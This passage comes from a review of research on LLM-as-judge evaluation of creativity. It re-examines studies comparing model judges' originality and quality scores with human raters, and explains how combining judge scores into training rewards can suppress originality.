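| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The judges agreed most with people on originality and least on attractiveness. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the difference, because the students' ratings were equally reliable on both. The judges reached nearly two-thirds of the ceiling on originality and about a ninth on attractiveness.

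(The ceilings are probably a little low. The reliability statistic counts it against the students if some were harsher than others, but all five rated every text, so harshness did not affect the order of the averages.)

This result goes against the simplest version of the worry about merged scores. If the judges' originality scores were really quality scores, and their idea of quality matched people's, they should have done about as well on attractiveness as on originality. Their originality scores may still reflect an idea of quality that differs from people's.

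*CLIN* doesn't settle this, because it correlates each judge score only with the human rating of the same name. The target test also needs the correlation between the judges' originality scores and the students' attractiveness ratings, which could easily be higher than the 0.07 for the judges' attractiveness scores. The students' own ratings of originality and attractiveness correlated at 0.56, so if originality were the only link between the judges' originality scores and the students' attractiveness ratings, that correlation would be about 0.40 × 0.56, or 0.22. The judges' originality scores would then predict which texts people find attractive better than the judges' attractiveness scores do.

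The pattern in the students' ratings resembles the usual definition of creativity. Originality, attractiveness and overall creativity correlated with one another at 0.56 to 0.58. Creativity correlated much more weakly with idea fluency (0.29) and elaboration (0.25), whereas the judge that Tutone and colleagues tested on stories gave creativity scores that followed elaboration most closely.

People may also have merged originality and attractiveness. Correcting the correlation of 0.56 for reliabilities of 0.40 each gives 1.4, which is impossible for a correlation. The most likely explanation is that individual students who liked a text rated it higher on both dimensions. The low reliability estimates may also contribute, and so may pooling the two kinds of text, since any general difference between them adds to the correlation.

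The definition of originality probably helped the judges. Students and judges had to look for clichés and unexpected word combinations, which are visible in a single sentence. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, so they should be good at recognising stock phrases. A stale premise, as in the academy story, is harder to recognise, but these texts are too short to have a premise.

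None of the usual ways to improve a judge made a consistent difference:

- Scored examples generally lowered agreement with people. GPT-4.1, which coped best with them, reached 0.34 on originality.
- A majority vote of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 gave 0.41 on originality and 0.06 on attractiveness.
- A debate, in which the same three models saw one another's scores and could revise their own, gave 0.42 and 0.12.

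Voting and debate remove errors that differ from judge to judge, but if seven judges share a taste that people don't have, adding more judges won't help.

Comparing each text with a reference worked for Li and colleagues but made the originality scores worse here. With this method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with people was 0.28 on originality. On attractiveness it was 0.34, far above the 0.07 average for direct scoring. The references were random texts on the same topic rather than strong ones, and the results changed with the choice of reference. The method may suit judging impressions that are hard to put on a scale, such as beauty, more than spotting clichés.

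The judges' scores also changed with how the question was asked. DeepSeek-V3 scored originality in a separate prompt, then together with the other dimensions, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.67. The correlation between scores for the original question and a paraphrased version was 0.64. Some of the change may be random.

The researchers built a set of simple measures, also called CLIN, to replace the judge. For originality, they multiplied a rescaled perplexity by the distance between a text's meaning and the average for its topic. This correlated with the students' originality ratings at 0.45 over all 200 texts. On the human texts, it did at least as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge overall, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations was wide, from −0.11 to 0.30.

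Perplexity works better here than it did on Reddit stories, probably because these texts are well formed, so an unlikely phrase is more often an original one.

The elaboration measure only counts the different content words in a text. It correlated with people's elaboration ratings at 0.67 and did better than Claude on the human texts, so elaboration ratings for a sentence or two largely reflect how many different content words the text contains.

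### Why an earlier Persian study found strong agreement

A year earlier, the same research group's *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed strongly with people on what appear to be the same texts. Two annotators rated 100 human and 100 GPT-3.5 texts from 1 to 5, answering three questions for each of four dimensions. "Fluency" in that study means linguistic fluency, or whether the text is grammatical and sounds natural. The table shows intraclass correlations, which measure how close two sets of scores are and fall when one rater is harsher than the other.

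| Comparison | Originality | Linguistic fluency |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators, human texts | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Claude and the annotators' average, human texts | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| The two annotators, model texts | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Claude and the annotators' average, model texts | 0.46 | 0.69 |

On human texts, Claude agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, on both dimensions. On model texts, it came close to that level on linguistic fluency but fell well short on originality. This is weaker than "strong agreement" suggests, because people mostly use these judges on model-written text. GPT-4o did better on the originality of model texts (0.57), but Tourajmehr and colleagues did not choose it. GPT-4o tended to score model texts above human ones, and its linguistic fluency scores for human texts correlated negatively with people's (−0.26).

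Several differences in method could explain why *CLIN* found weaker agreement. The earlier study's questions were more like a checklist. One of its three originality questions asked whether the sentence contained a simile, metaphor, antithesis or hyperbole, which a judge can look for without assessing originality. Averaging three answers also removes noise that remains in a single 1–3 rating.

The human ratings were also more consistent. The two annotators met to align their standards before rating and agreed at about 0.7 on originality, whereas the average of *CLIN*'s five students had a reliability of only 0.40, too low for a judge to agree with it closely.

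The two statistics aren't interchangeable either. Some versions of the intraclass correlation measure the reliability of two raters' average, which is higher than that of a single rater. If the earlier study used such a version, its 0.65 and 0.46 would be 0.48 and 0.30 for a single rater. *CLIN*'s 0.40 falls between those figures, so the two studies may not disagree much about originality.

### Film plots that had to be both logical and original

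In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked judges to identify creative texts instead of ranking them. They labelled 150 film synopses written by people as creative and 150 plots written by models as uncreative. To check these labels, they showed 18 annotators 100 pairs, and the annotators picked the human plot as more creative in 88.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge that Lu and colleagues tried, rated each plot from 1 to 5 on background, logic, development and originality. They counted a plot as creative if it scored at least 4 on both logic and originality. Only three of the 300 plots did, all of them written by humans, so the judge missed 147 of the 150 human plots. Its accuracy was 0.51, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

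This failure is the reverse of the ceiling effect in the study by Tutone and colleagues, whose judge gave 100 model stories a 5 for originality. Here the judge hardly ever gave a high score, even to published films. An evaluator who counts the texts above a fixed score would find both judges useless, but only the judge in the Tutone study could not tell texts apart.

The judge's average ratings were 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the model plots, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.55. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random human plot outscores a random model plot about three-quarters of the time. That is below the annotators' 88% but well above the 50% expected from guessing. The main problem was the cut-off of 4, and a lower one would have raised the accuracy considerably.

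Because a plot had to pass on both dimensions, the 0.51 doesn't show which of them was responsible. The judge rated most plots below 4 on originality alone, so logic can't be the only cause. The labels are also crude because they depend only on who wrote a plot. Model plots in this set have recognizable patterns, such as saying that a character's life "takes a turn" when something happens, and a judge could use these to separate the two groups without considering originality.

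A smaller test by Lu and colleagues resembles the edit experiments. They collected three tellings of the same film plots, one from Wikipedia and two from spoiler sites. A plot's originality is the same in each telling, so its score should be too. The judge's average scores were 2.85, 2.85 and 2.65. The 0.20 difference is small compared with the spread of about 0.8 among plots, though Lu and colleagues list it as an inconsistency. Scores for individual films could still have changed more than the averages did, and the judge may have recognised some of the films.

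Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of just 0.159 between a judge and human reviewers, but they were rating the "contribution" of machine-learning papers, not stories. The judge read only each paper's introduction.

### Experts and lay readers who disagree

The comparisons so far have each measured agreement with one group of raters. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, had three kinds of raters score the same stories. They asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of about five sentences, each around three given words such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and kept 431.

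The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience. The lay readers were 96 people recruited online, with five ratings for each of 273 stories. The model judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. All rated creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness on a five-point scale. The table shows average ratings, followed by the range of correlations among each group's four sets of ratings.

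| Raters | Originality, human stories | Originality, model stories | Effectiveness, human stories | Effectiveness, model stories | Correlations among the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.96 | 2.70 | 3.87 | 2.17 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Lay readers | 2.48 | 3.47 | 2.70 | 3.33 | 0.64–0.74 |
| Model judges | 2.33 | 4.22 | 2.86 | 4.14 | 0.92–0.99 |

The experts rated the human stories as more original and more effective, while the lay readers and the judges rated the model stories higher on both. The judges favored the model stories more strongly than the lay readers did, by 1.89 points on originality compared with 0.99. The judges' ratings differed from the experts' by about as much on originality as on effectiveness.

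An evaluator could therefore report that these judges agree or disagree with people, depending on who the human raters were. The judges were also the most consistent group, with a reliability of 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts and 0.43 to 0.71 for the lay readers. However, they ranked human and model stories in the opposite order from the experts.

The correlations in the last column are high for all raters and highest for the judges, at 0.92 to 0.99. The judges' four scores are therefore close to a single score. Because of these correlations, Ismayilzada and colleagues analysed only the creativity ratings from then on.

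Part of the correlation between originality and effectiveness scores comes from mixing human and model stories, because a rater who prefers one group scores it higher on everything. If the two groups were the same size and the two scores were uncorrelated within each group, the averages and spreads in the study would still produce a correlation of about 0.49 for the experts and 0.60 for the judges. Correlations computed separately for human and model stories would be lower and more informative.

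The lay readers' lower correlations don't mean that they were better at separating originality from effectiveness, because their ratings were also the noisiest.

To find out what drove the ratings, Ismayilzada and colleagues predicted each group's creativity scores from six features of the stories. The number of unique words had a weight of 0.42 for the judges and 0.37 for the lay readers, but only 0.03 for the experts. Semantic diversity, meaning how different a story was from the others written for the same three words, had a weight of 0.56 for the experts, −0.32 for the lay readers and −0.58 for the judges. So the judges gave higher creativity scores to stories that had more unique words and resembled the others, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding originality.

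However, the regression had no term for whether a person or a model wrote each story, and the models' stories were longer than the human ones and more alike. A rater who preferred the model stories for some other reason, such as their polish, would appear to reward length and similarity. Running the regression on the model stories alone would separate the two explanations.

The experts' ratings have a similar problem. The experts correctly guessed whether a person or a model had written a story 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the lay readers and 71% for the judges. If the experts recognised a model's style and disliked it, they may have marked the story down for originality even when its idea was good. Recognition can't fully explain the experts' ratings, since the lay readers usually recognised the model stories too and still preferred them.

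## Agreement with human raters on short ideas and research proposals

Raters find it hard to separate a story's originality from its craft because they see the idea only through the prose. This is easier with short ideas. An unusual use for a paperclip can be described in five words, which leaves almost no room for polish or length, and its quality depends on whether it would work. An idea can also rate high on originality and low on quality, or the reverse. A paperclip works well as a bookmark, but that use is familiar, while using one as a ship's anchor would be unexpected and useless.

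Raters can check whether a research idea is new by looking up earlier papers. Peer reviewers also comment on the originality of thousands of papers a year, so researchers have plenty of human judgments to compare with a language model's. Full proposals are still hard to rate for quality, because often nobody knows whether a method will work until someone tries it.

### Uses for common objects

Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, had four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all old now) judge one another's answers to the Alternate Uses Task. They asked each model for 15 five-word uses for each of five objects: a fork, a wallet, soap, a cotton swab and a paperclip. One prompt asked for five common uses and another for five creative ones. The last five, the "highly creative" uses, came from a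 long prompt followed by four rounds of pressure, such as "Really? Is this the best you can do?"

Each model then judged all 60 uses for an object in four formats, scoring them from 1 to 5 or ranking them, and seeing them all at once or in groups of 12. Al Rabeyah and colleagues averaged the results over the five uses that shared a writer and a creativity level, which left 12 averages per object. Averaged over the four formats, the correlation between two judges' orderings of these averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. The judges' correlations with the expected order (highly creative, then creative, then common) ranged from 0.77 to 0.97.

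The task was easy, which could explain these high figures. Suppose two judges both sort the 12 averages correctly into the three levels, then order the four writers within each level at random. The average ranks of the levels are 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5, and the overall average is 6.5. Differences between levels therefore account for 4 × 4² + 4 × 0² + 4 × 4² = 128 of the total squared variation of 143 in the ranks 1 to 12, so the judges' expected correlation is 128 / 143, or about 0.90. Two judges could thus reach the reported level of agreement without agreeing on which of two "highly creative" sets was more creative.

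No people rated the uses, either. The expected order comes from the prompts. The earlier study found that the more forceful prompts produced more creative answers, but it also used a language model to rate the answers.

Al Rabeyah and colleagues report that no model favored its own answers, and their published spreads limit how large any such preference could be. When the judges scored all 60 uses together, the standard deviation of the four judges' average scores for any one model's uses was between 0.09 and 0.16. One judge's average can differ from the average of the other three by at most about 2.3 times the standard deviation, which happens when those three agree exactly. So no judge can have scored its own uses more than about 0.4 points above the others' average. The five-word limit probably helped, since it removed the explanations that inflated GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers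 in the study by Domanti and colleagues. But all the uses came from models, so the experiment can't detect a preference for model answers over human ones.

The judge prompt also makes it impossible to separate originality from usefulness. It defines less creative ideas as "closer to common use and unfeasible/imaginary" and more creative ideas as closer to unexpected uses that are also practical. The paperclip bookmark is common but practical, and the paperclip anchor is unexpected but unfeasible. The prompt doesn't establish which should rank higher, so a judge has to decide how to weigh originality against practicality.

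### Originality and utility on separate scales

Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) scored originality and utility separately in *Breaking Homogeneity*, which is mainly about whether giving a model varied personas makes its answers more creative. Gemma-4-31B wrote the uses, and Qwen3.6-27B, a model from a different family, rated each use from 1 to 5 for originality, surprise and utility, and separately for overall creativity.

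To validate the judge, Moon and colleagues used 139 answers to the same task that two people had rated for an earlier study by Stevenson and others. The table shows Spearman correlations.

| Dimension | Judge and rater 1 | Judge and rater 2 | Rater 1 and rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Utility | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The judge agreed with each rater on originality nearly as well as the two raters agreed with each other. It fell further short on utility, and furthest on surprise, where the raters agreed most. Moon and colleagues report that the judge reached 95% of the human level on originality, but that figure is too high because it compares the judge's correlation with the average of the two raters (0.635) to the correlation between two single raters (0.669), and an average is less noisy than a single rating. The judge's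 correlation with each rater separately was 83% to 90% of the correlation between the raters.

Eight more answers had two ratings but were coded as invalid. Including them lowered the judge's correlation with the average human originality rating from 0.635 to 0.555, but lowered the correlation between the two raters only from 0.669 to 0.642. This matters for evaluations of unusual ideas, which will contain more of these odd answers than most evaluations.

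The judge's scores for different prompts suggest that originality and utility diverged. Two prompts in this table are the ones Al Rabeyah and colleagues used for common and creative uses.

| Prompt | Originality | Surprise | Utility | Overall creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common uses | 1.68 | 1.34 | 4.86 | 2.02 |
| Creative uses | 2.63 | 2.23 | 4.30 | 2.72 |
| Creative uses, with personas written for the task | 3.29 | 2.65 | 3.59 | 3.05 |
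| Creative uses, with a longer creativity prompt | 3.17 | 2.66 | 3.38 | 3.19 |

Originality scores went up while utility scores went down, as one would expect, since the common uses of an object are common because they work. A judge with a strong halo effect would have raised both scores for the answers it liked. The overall creativity score also rose, so the judge gave more weight to unexpectedness than to practicality, even though its instructions mentioned both.

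A negative relation doesn't prove that a judge rates originality and utility separately, though. A judge could compute utility as 6 minus originality, and the second score would then add no information. The last two rows are evidence against that possibility, because the personas written for the task scored higher than the longer prompt on both originality and utility. The differences are small (0.12 and 0.21 points) but larger than the reported margins of error for these averages.

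These are averages over whole prompts, so a judge might rate answers to creative prompts as less practical overall and still fail to identify the more practical of two creative answers. The validation on the 139 answers covers individual answers, but it doesn't include the correlation between the judge's originality scores and people's utility ratings, which the target test needs. Since practical answers are often unoriginal, that correlation should probably be near zero or negative for a good judge.

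The same judge did much worse on quality in another task. Moon and colleagues had it rate 750 chat responses from 25 models, each of which about 25 people had also rated. Its quality scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.16, while two halves of the human raters correlated with each other at 0.62. Its scores were also 0.69 points too high on average. More than half of the responses had a human average of 4 or above, which makes them hard to rank. Still, the judge was far closer to people on the originality of a short idea than on the quality of a long answer. *CLIN* also found that judges agreed with students better on originality than on attractiveness when rating short Persian texts.

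Moon and colleagues also measured originality without a judge, as the distance in meaning between an answer and a set of common uses. As a control, they gave the writing model personas made of nonsense words. The resulting answers also contained nonsense, such as "shield from nasnorn rain", which they deleted before measuring. These answers still scored 15.89 on distance, far above those from randomly chosen real personas (11.89) and about level with those from personas written for the task (15.46). The judge gave them 2.85, only slightly above the answers from random personas (2.78) and well below those from the task personas (3.29), so the nonsense seems to have inflated the judge's scores much less.

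### Model-written research questions

Research ideas are harder to judge, and the results are worse. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) uses research questions, because a question can be novel or stale before anyone has proposed a method. The questions come from 746 recent computer science papers. For each paper, models identified the earlier papers that had influenced it and the gaps it set out to fill, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote the questions that the paper addresses. Human judges checked 50 of the 1,434 questions and agreed that the papers addressed all 50. The substance of the questions comes from the papers, although a model worded them.

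Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the same earlier papers and wrote five questions each. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, on non-obviousness, and on whether it addressed a gap in earlier work.

For each dimension, Sinhahajari and colleagues compared the highest-scoring of the model's five questions with the authors' question. When Gemini scored each question alone, GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.67 for originality and the authors' questions averaged 1.90. For addressing a gap, the averages were 2.98 and 2.01.

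However, taking the best of five questions favors the models. The highest of five independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Originality scores for the authors' questions had a standard deviation of 1.00, so if GPT-5.5's questions were equally original and varied as much, its best question should score about 3, the top of the scale. It scored lower. The expected advantage is probably smaller than this, because five questions about the same papers are likely to vary less than questions about different papers. Still, the scores alone don't show that the judge thought a typical GPT-5.5 question was more original than the authors'.

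Two experts compared 50 of the authors' questions with GPT-5.5's best question for the same paper and picked the less obvious one in each pair, without knowing which was which. The judges made the same comparisons using the same rubric.

| Rater | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Chose the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
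| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Polish can't easily explain this difference, since models wrote both questions in every pair. Self-preference can't easily explain it either, because Gemini wrote the authors' versions and still chose GPT-5.5's questions ten times as often. The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the structure of a research gap but were narrow and too closely tied to the earlier papers. Judges may therefore respond to research-gap language much as they respond to elaboration in short ideas.

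The results are less informative about individual questions. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, but they would have agreed on 49% by chance because both usually chose the authors' question. The table gives kappa, calculated from the published percentages.

| Pair of raters | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 60% | 49% | 0.21 |
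| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% | 0.09 |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% | 0.06 |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% | 0.06 |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% | 0.03 |

The judges and the experts had opposite general preferences, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses a judge to compare a model's ideas with people's. Apart from that preference, there was little agreement, even between the two experts, about which pairs were exceptions. With 50 pairs, differences of a few points between these kappas are not meaningful.

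The experts also rated only non-obviousness. No person rated a question's importance or clarity, so the ratings can't show whether the judges' originality scores followed either one.

### Asking about narrowness instead

Since the experts had complained about narrow questions, Sinhahajari and colleagues had the judges score source-boundedness, the degree to which a question stays close to a single earlier paper, dataset or measure, from 0 to 3. Gemini rated the authors' question less source-bound in 82% of the same 50 pairs, and DeepSeek did so in 90%.

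These judgments matched Expert 1's choices for non-obviousness on 72% and 76% of the pairs, up from 22% and 28% when the judges rated non-obviousness themselves. Agreement with Expert 2 rose less, from 40% to 46% and from 34% to 50%. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that narrowness is closely related to what experts mean by non-obvious, and that judges miss it unless asked about it.

However, always choosing the authors' question would match Expert 1 on 78% of the pairs and Expert 2 on 56%, more often than either judge did. The judges came closer to the experts because they now favored the authors' questions too, and there is little sign that they could identify which of those questions the experts had found obvious.

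A follow-up experiment gave similar results. When Sinhahajari and colleagues removed some constraints from Gemini's question-writing prompt, its questions became broader, and the average source-boundedness of its best questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the authors' questions. On a fresh sample of 50 pairs, the experts still chose the authors' questions 62% and 56% of the time. The judges' narrowness scores now matched the experts' choices on only 42% to 50% of the pairs, again below what the simple rule would give, so it is hard to accept Sinhahajari and colleagues' description of this as strong alignment.

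When the questions became broader in the follow-up, Gemini's average originality score fell from 2.39 to 1.90 and its non-obviousness score from 1.81 to 1.46, while its score for addressing a gap hardly changed (2.96 to 2.95). The experts apparently rewarded breadth, and a judge that did the same would have scored the broader questions higher on originality. Gemini seems to have treated specific detail as a sign of originality, although the new prompt may also have changed the questions in other ways.

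Distance in meaning doesn't capture narrowness either. Sinhahajari and colleagues tried two text-comparison tools, and on both, the authors' questions were closer to the earlier papers than the models' questions were. A question can use the same terms as earlier work and still open a new direction, or use new terms to propose a small adjustment.

### How much a novelty judge depends on its prompt

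If two reasonable prompts produce different verdicts on the same idea, at least one verdict is wrong, whether or not the idea is novel. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) used this to test novelty judges on research abstracts, changing one feature of the judge's setup at a time.

Sternlicht and colleagues took their human labels from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality. An expert checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on whether they were positive or negative in 94% of cases. Papers counted as novel if most reviewers praised their originality and none disputed it, and as less novel if most disputed it and none praised it. They also removed results from the abstracts, because untested ideas have none.

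For a second comparison, the researchers replaced the less novel papers with ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only a topic area and an instruction to generate a novel idea. They assumed that each of these ideas was less novel than the best human papers. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the source of each idea, including 25 pairs that the best judge in the pairwise tests had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time.

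Six judges decided whether each idea was novel enough for a top conference. The table shows their scores on the comparison with generated ideas. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a judge finds the novel ideas without calling others novel, and likewise for the ideas that aren't novel.

| Judge | Standard prompt | No warning against trivial ideas | No definition of novelty | With five related abstracts | One call instead of three |
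|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 82.4 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 92.5 | 89.2 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 75.9 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 64.6 | 72.5 | 71.9 |

Using one call instead of a majority of three moved the scores by less than 3 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Removing a warning against crediting trivial ideas raised some scores and lowered others, by up to 12.7 points. An evaluator choosing between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pick Opus with the warning in place and Sonnet without it.

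The column without a definition is the most relevant to separate scoring. Removing the definition of novelty improved the scores of three judges, lowered those of two, and left GPT-5.1's about the same. So these judges already have a working notion of novelty, and it can match the reviewers' view better than the definition in the prompt does. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a score will follow their definition of originality, even a careful one.

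Giving the judges five related abstracts from before the submission deadline changed little here, and only GPT-5.2 gained clearly. On the comparison between human papers, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gained about 6 points. Related abstracts should help in judging novelty more than in judging other qualities, since novelty depends on earlier work, but five abstracts may not include the paper that already presented the idea.

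Pairwise judging was even less stable. Sternlicht and colleagues told the judge that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. For some judges, this reversed the verdict on more than half of the pairs and shifted accuracy by more than 50 points, occasionally to below chance. The effect was larger when one idea in the pair was model-written, as is usual when evaluating a system that generates ideas.

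RINoBench (March 2026), a benchmark of novelty judgments on research ideas, found that judges avoided the ends of the scale. The most derivative and the most original ideas therefore get similar scores, which makes the scores less useful to evaluators, who most need to tell those ideas apart.

The scores in the table look much better than the weak agreement between a judge and peer reviewers that Lu and colleagues reported. The measures differ, but the choice of papers also matters, because Sternlicht and colleagues kept only papers whose reviewers all leaned the same way. The judges would presumably do worse on papers that divided reviewers.

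The novelty labels also depend on quality. A paper counted as novel only if it was also accepted and had an average rating in the top tenth of its area, and as less novel only if it was rejected and had a rating in the bottom tenth. A judge that ignored novelty and scored only the overall quality of the research could therefore do very well. The comparison with generated ideas has the same problem, because the human ideas come from top papers while the generated ones were produced in a single attempt.

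The reviews could support a better test, because some submissions must have struck reviewers as new but badly argued or poorly tested, and others as solid but incremental. These are the research equivalents of the lost-property story and the academy story. If a judge gave higher novelty scores to the rejected but original papers than to the accepted but incremental ones, its scores would be tracking novelty. The opposite ranking would mean they were tracking quality. The abstracts would have to be similar in length and polish, because rejected papers are probably less clearly written.

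## How AI feedback merges originality and quality in training

An evaluator who distrusts a judge's originality score can ignore it. A developer who trains a model on that score can't, because training moves the model toward whatever the judge rewards. This use of a judge's scores or preferences as the training signal for another model is AI feedback, and it usually has four steps:

1. The developer gives the model a prompt and samples several answers.
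2. A judge scores each answer, or picks the better of two.
3. The developer combines the scores into one number, the reward, or into one winner per pair.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more likely and low-reward answers less likely.

Originality can drop out during sampling, judging or combining, and the final adjustment can't restore it.

A model's sampled answers to one prompt often resemble one another. If all eight stories in a batch are versions of the academy story, the judge has no original story to reward, however well it recognizes originality. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write stories. They warn that rewards may become more alike as training goes on, which can slow or stall learning. Partly for this reason, they added a human-written story to each group of sampled ones.

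### One question about overall quality

Many judge prompts mention originality but don't ask the judge to score it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints the prompt of Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic evaluation of chatbot answers. The prompt tells the judge to evaluate the quality of two answers, including their helpfulness, and to "consider the creativity and novelty of the assistant's answers when needed". The judge returns a single verdict, so nobody can tell whether creativity counted, or how much.

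*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reprints a similar prompt for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. The prompt includes the same line about creativity and an instruction to compare both answers with the judge's own. This may put original answers at a disadvantage, because the judge's answer is probably conventional.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) uses different prompts for different types of MT-Bench question. One grading prompt, for questions with a reference answer, has the judge consider correctness and helpfulness. Those criteria suit questions with a right answer, but if a developer reused the prompt to label stories, the labels would reward originality only incidentally.

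These evaluation prompts matter for training because they can also label pairs of answers, and step 4 then uses only the winner of each pair.

### A scale that mixes originality with craft

A judge that gives scores instead of picking a winner still merges originality and quality if each point on its scale describes both. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, had GPT-4o score 300-word science fiction stories from 0 to 5 on five aspects, such as character depth and world-building. For every aspect, a 0 meant signs of plagiarism or extremely poor, derivative writing, and a 5 meant highly creative and polished work.

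The lost-property story fits the description of a 2 quite well, with "some promising ideas but underdeveloped or inconsistent execution". The academy story doesn't fit any score, because its derivative ideas belong at the bottom of the scale and its cohesive, skilled execution belongs near the top. The judge has to choose whether to follow the criterion for originality or the one for execution, and the score doesn't show which it chose.

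Nine students rated some of the stories on the same scale, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.61 to 0.69. This shows that the judge applied the mixed scale much as people did, but it can't show that either separated originality from craft.

Li, Song and colleagues also measured novelty without a judge, by calculating distance in meaning from 1,003 classic science fiction works. The table compares five writing models that used the same procedure, in which three copies of a model critique one another's drafts. The judge's score in the table is the average over the five aspects.

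| Writing model | Judge's average score | Distance from classic science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.00 | 0.441 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.78 | 0.386 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.73 | 0.449 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.37 | 0.329 |

The judge scored the larger Llama model higher than the smaller one, but the larger model's stories were no further from the classics. GPT-4o scored highest, though its stories were only a middling distance from the classics. Li, Song and colleagues suggest that the judge may have favored GPT-4o's stories because the judge was also GPT-4o. They conclude that a bigger model mainly improves writing quality, so a judge's creativity score can rise without any gain in novelty.

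The distance measure is crude, though, because random text would also be far from the classics, as Li, Song and colleagues acknowledge. They used the judge's scores only to compare systems, not to train any, so the claim that training on such a scale would cause harm is an inference.

### Adding the scores together

Suppose the judge scores originality (O) and quality (Q) separately and well. The developer still needs one number per answer, and a natural choice is the average:

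R = 0.5Q + 0.5O

The weights are equal, but the two scores may not have equal influence, because influence also depends on how much each score varies. Say the quality scores of the sampled answers have a standard deviation of 1.0, the originality scores have one of 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. The variance of R is then

0.25 × 1.0² + 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26

Originality supplies 0.01 of the 0.26, or about 4%.

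The table shows how this affects the winning answers, assuming both scores follow bell curves. The last two columns give the average gain from keeping the highest-R answer out of five, compared with picking one at random.

| Standard deviation of originality scores | Originality's share of the variance in R | Pairs in which the more original answer wins | Gain in quality, best of five | Gain in originality, best of five |
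|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 75% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 65% | 1.04 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% | 1.14 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0% | no difference to reward | 1.16 | 0 |

At a standard deviation of 0.2, the more original answer wins only slightly more than half the time. Selection improves quality by 1.14 points and originality by 0.05, although the developer believes that originality makes up half of the reward.

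If the two scores are correlated, originality adds even less to R. At a correlation of 0.8, quality predicts most of the originality score, and the rest accounts for only about 1% of the variance in R.

The bottom row of the table is a realistic case, because the judge in the study by Tutone and colleagues gave all 100 model-written stories a 5 for originality. With O fixed at 5, R is 0.5Q + 2.5, which ranks answers exactly as Q does. Multiplying the scores, which gives 5Q, or taking the lower of the two, which is always Q, produces the same ranking.

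Some training algorithms remove the constant explicitly. Rajendhran and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

An answer becomes more likely when its advantage, the reward minus the group average, is positive. If every answer to a prompt has the same originality score, that score adds the same amount to each reward and to the group average, so it cancels, even if answers to other prompts have different originality scores. The originality score therefore affects training through its spread among answers to one prompt, which may be much smaller than its spread over a whole dataset.

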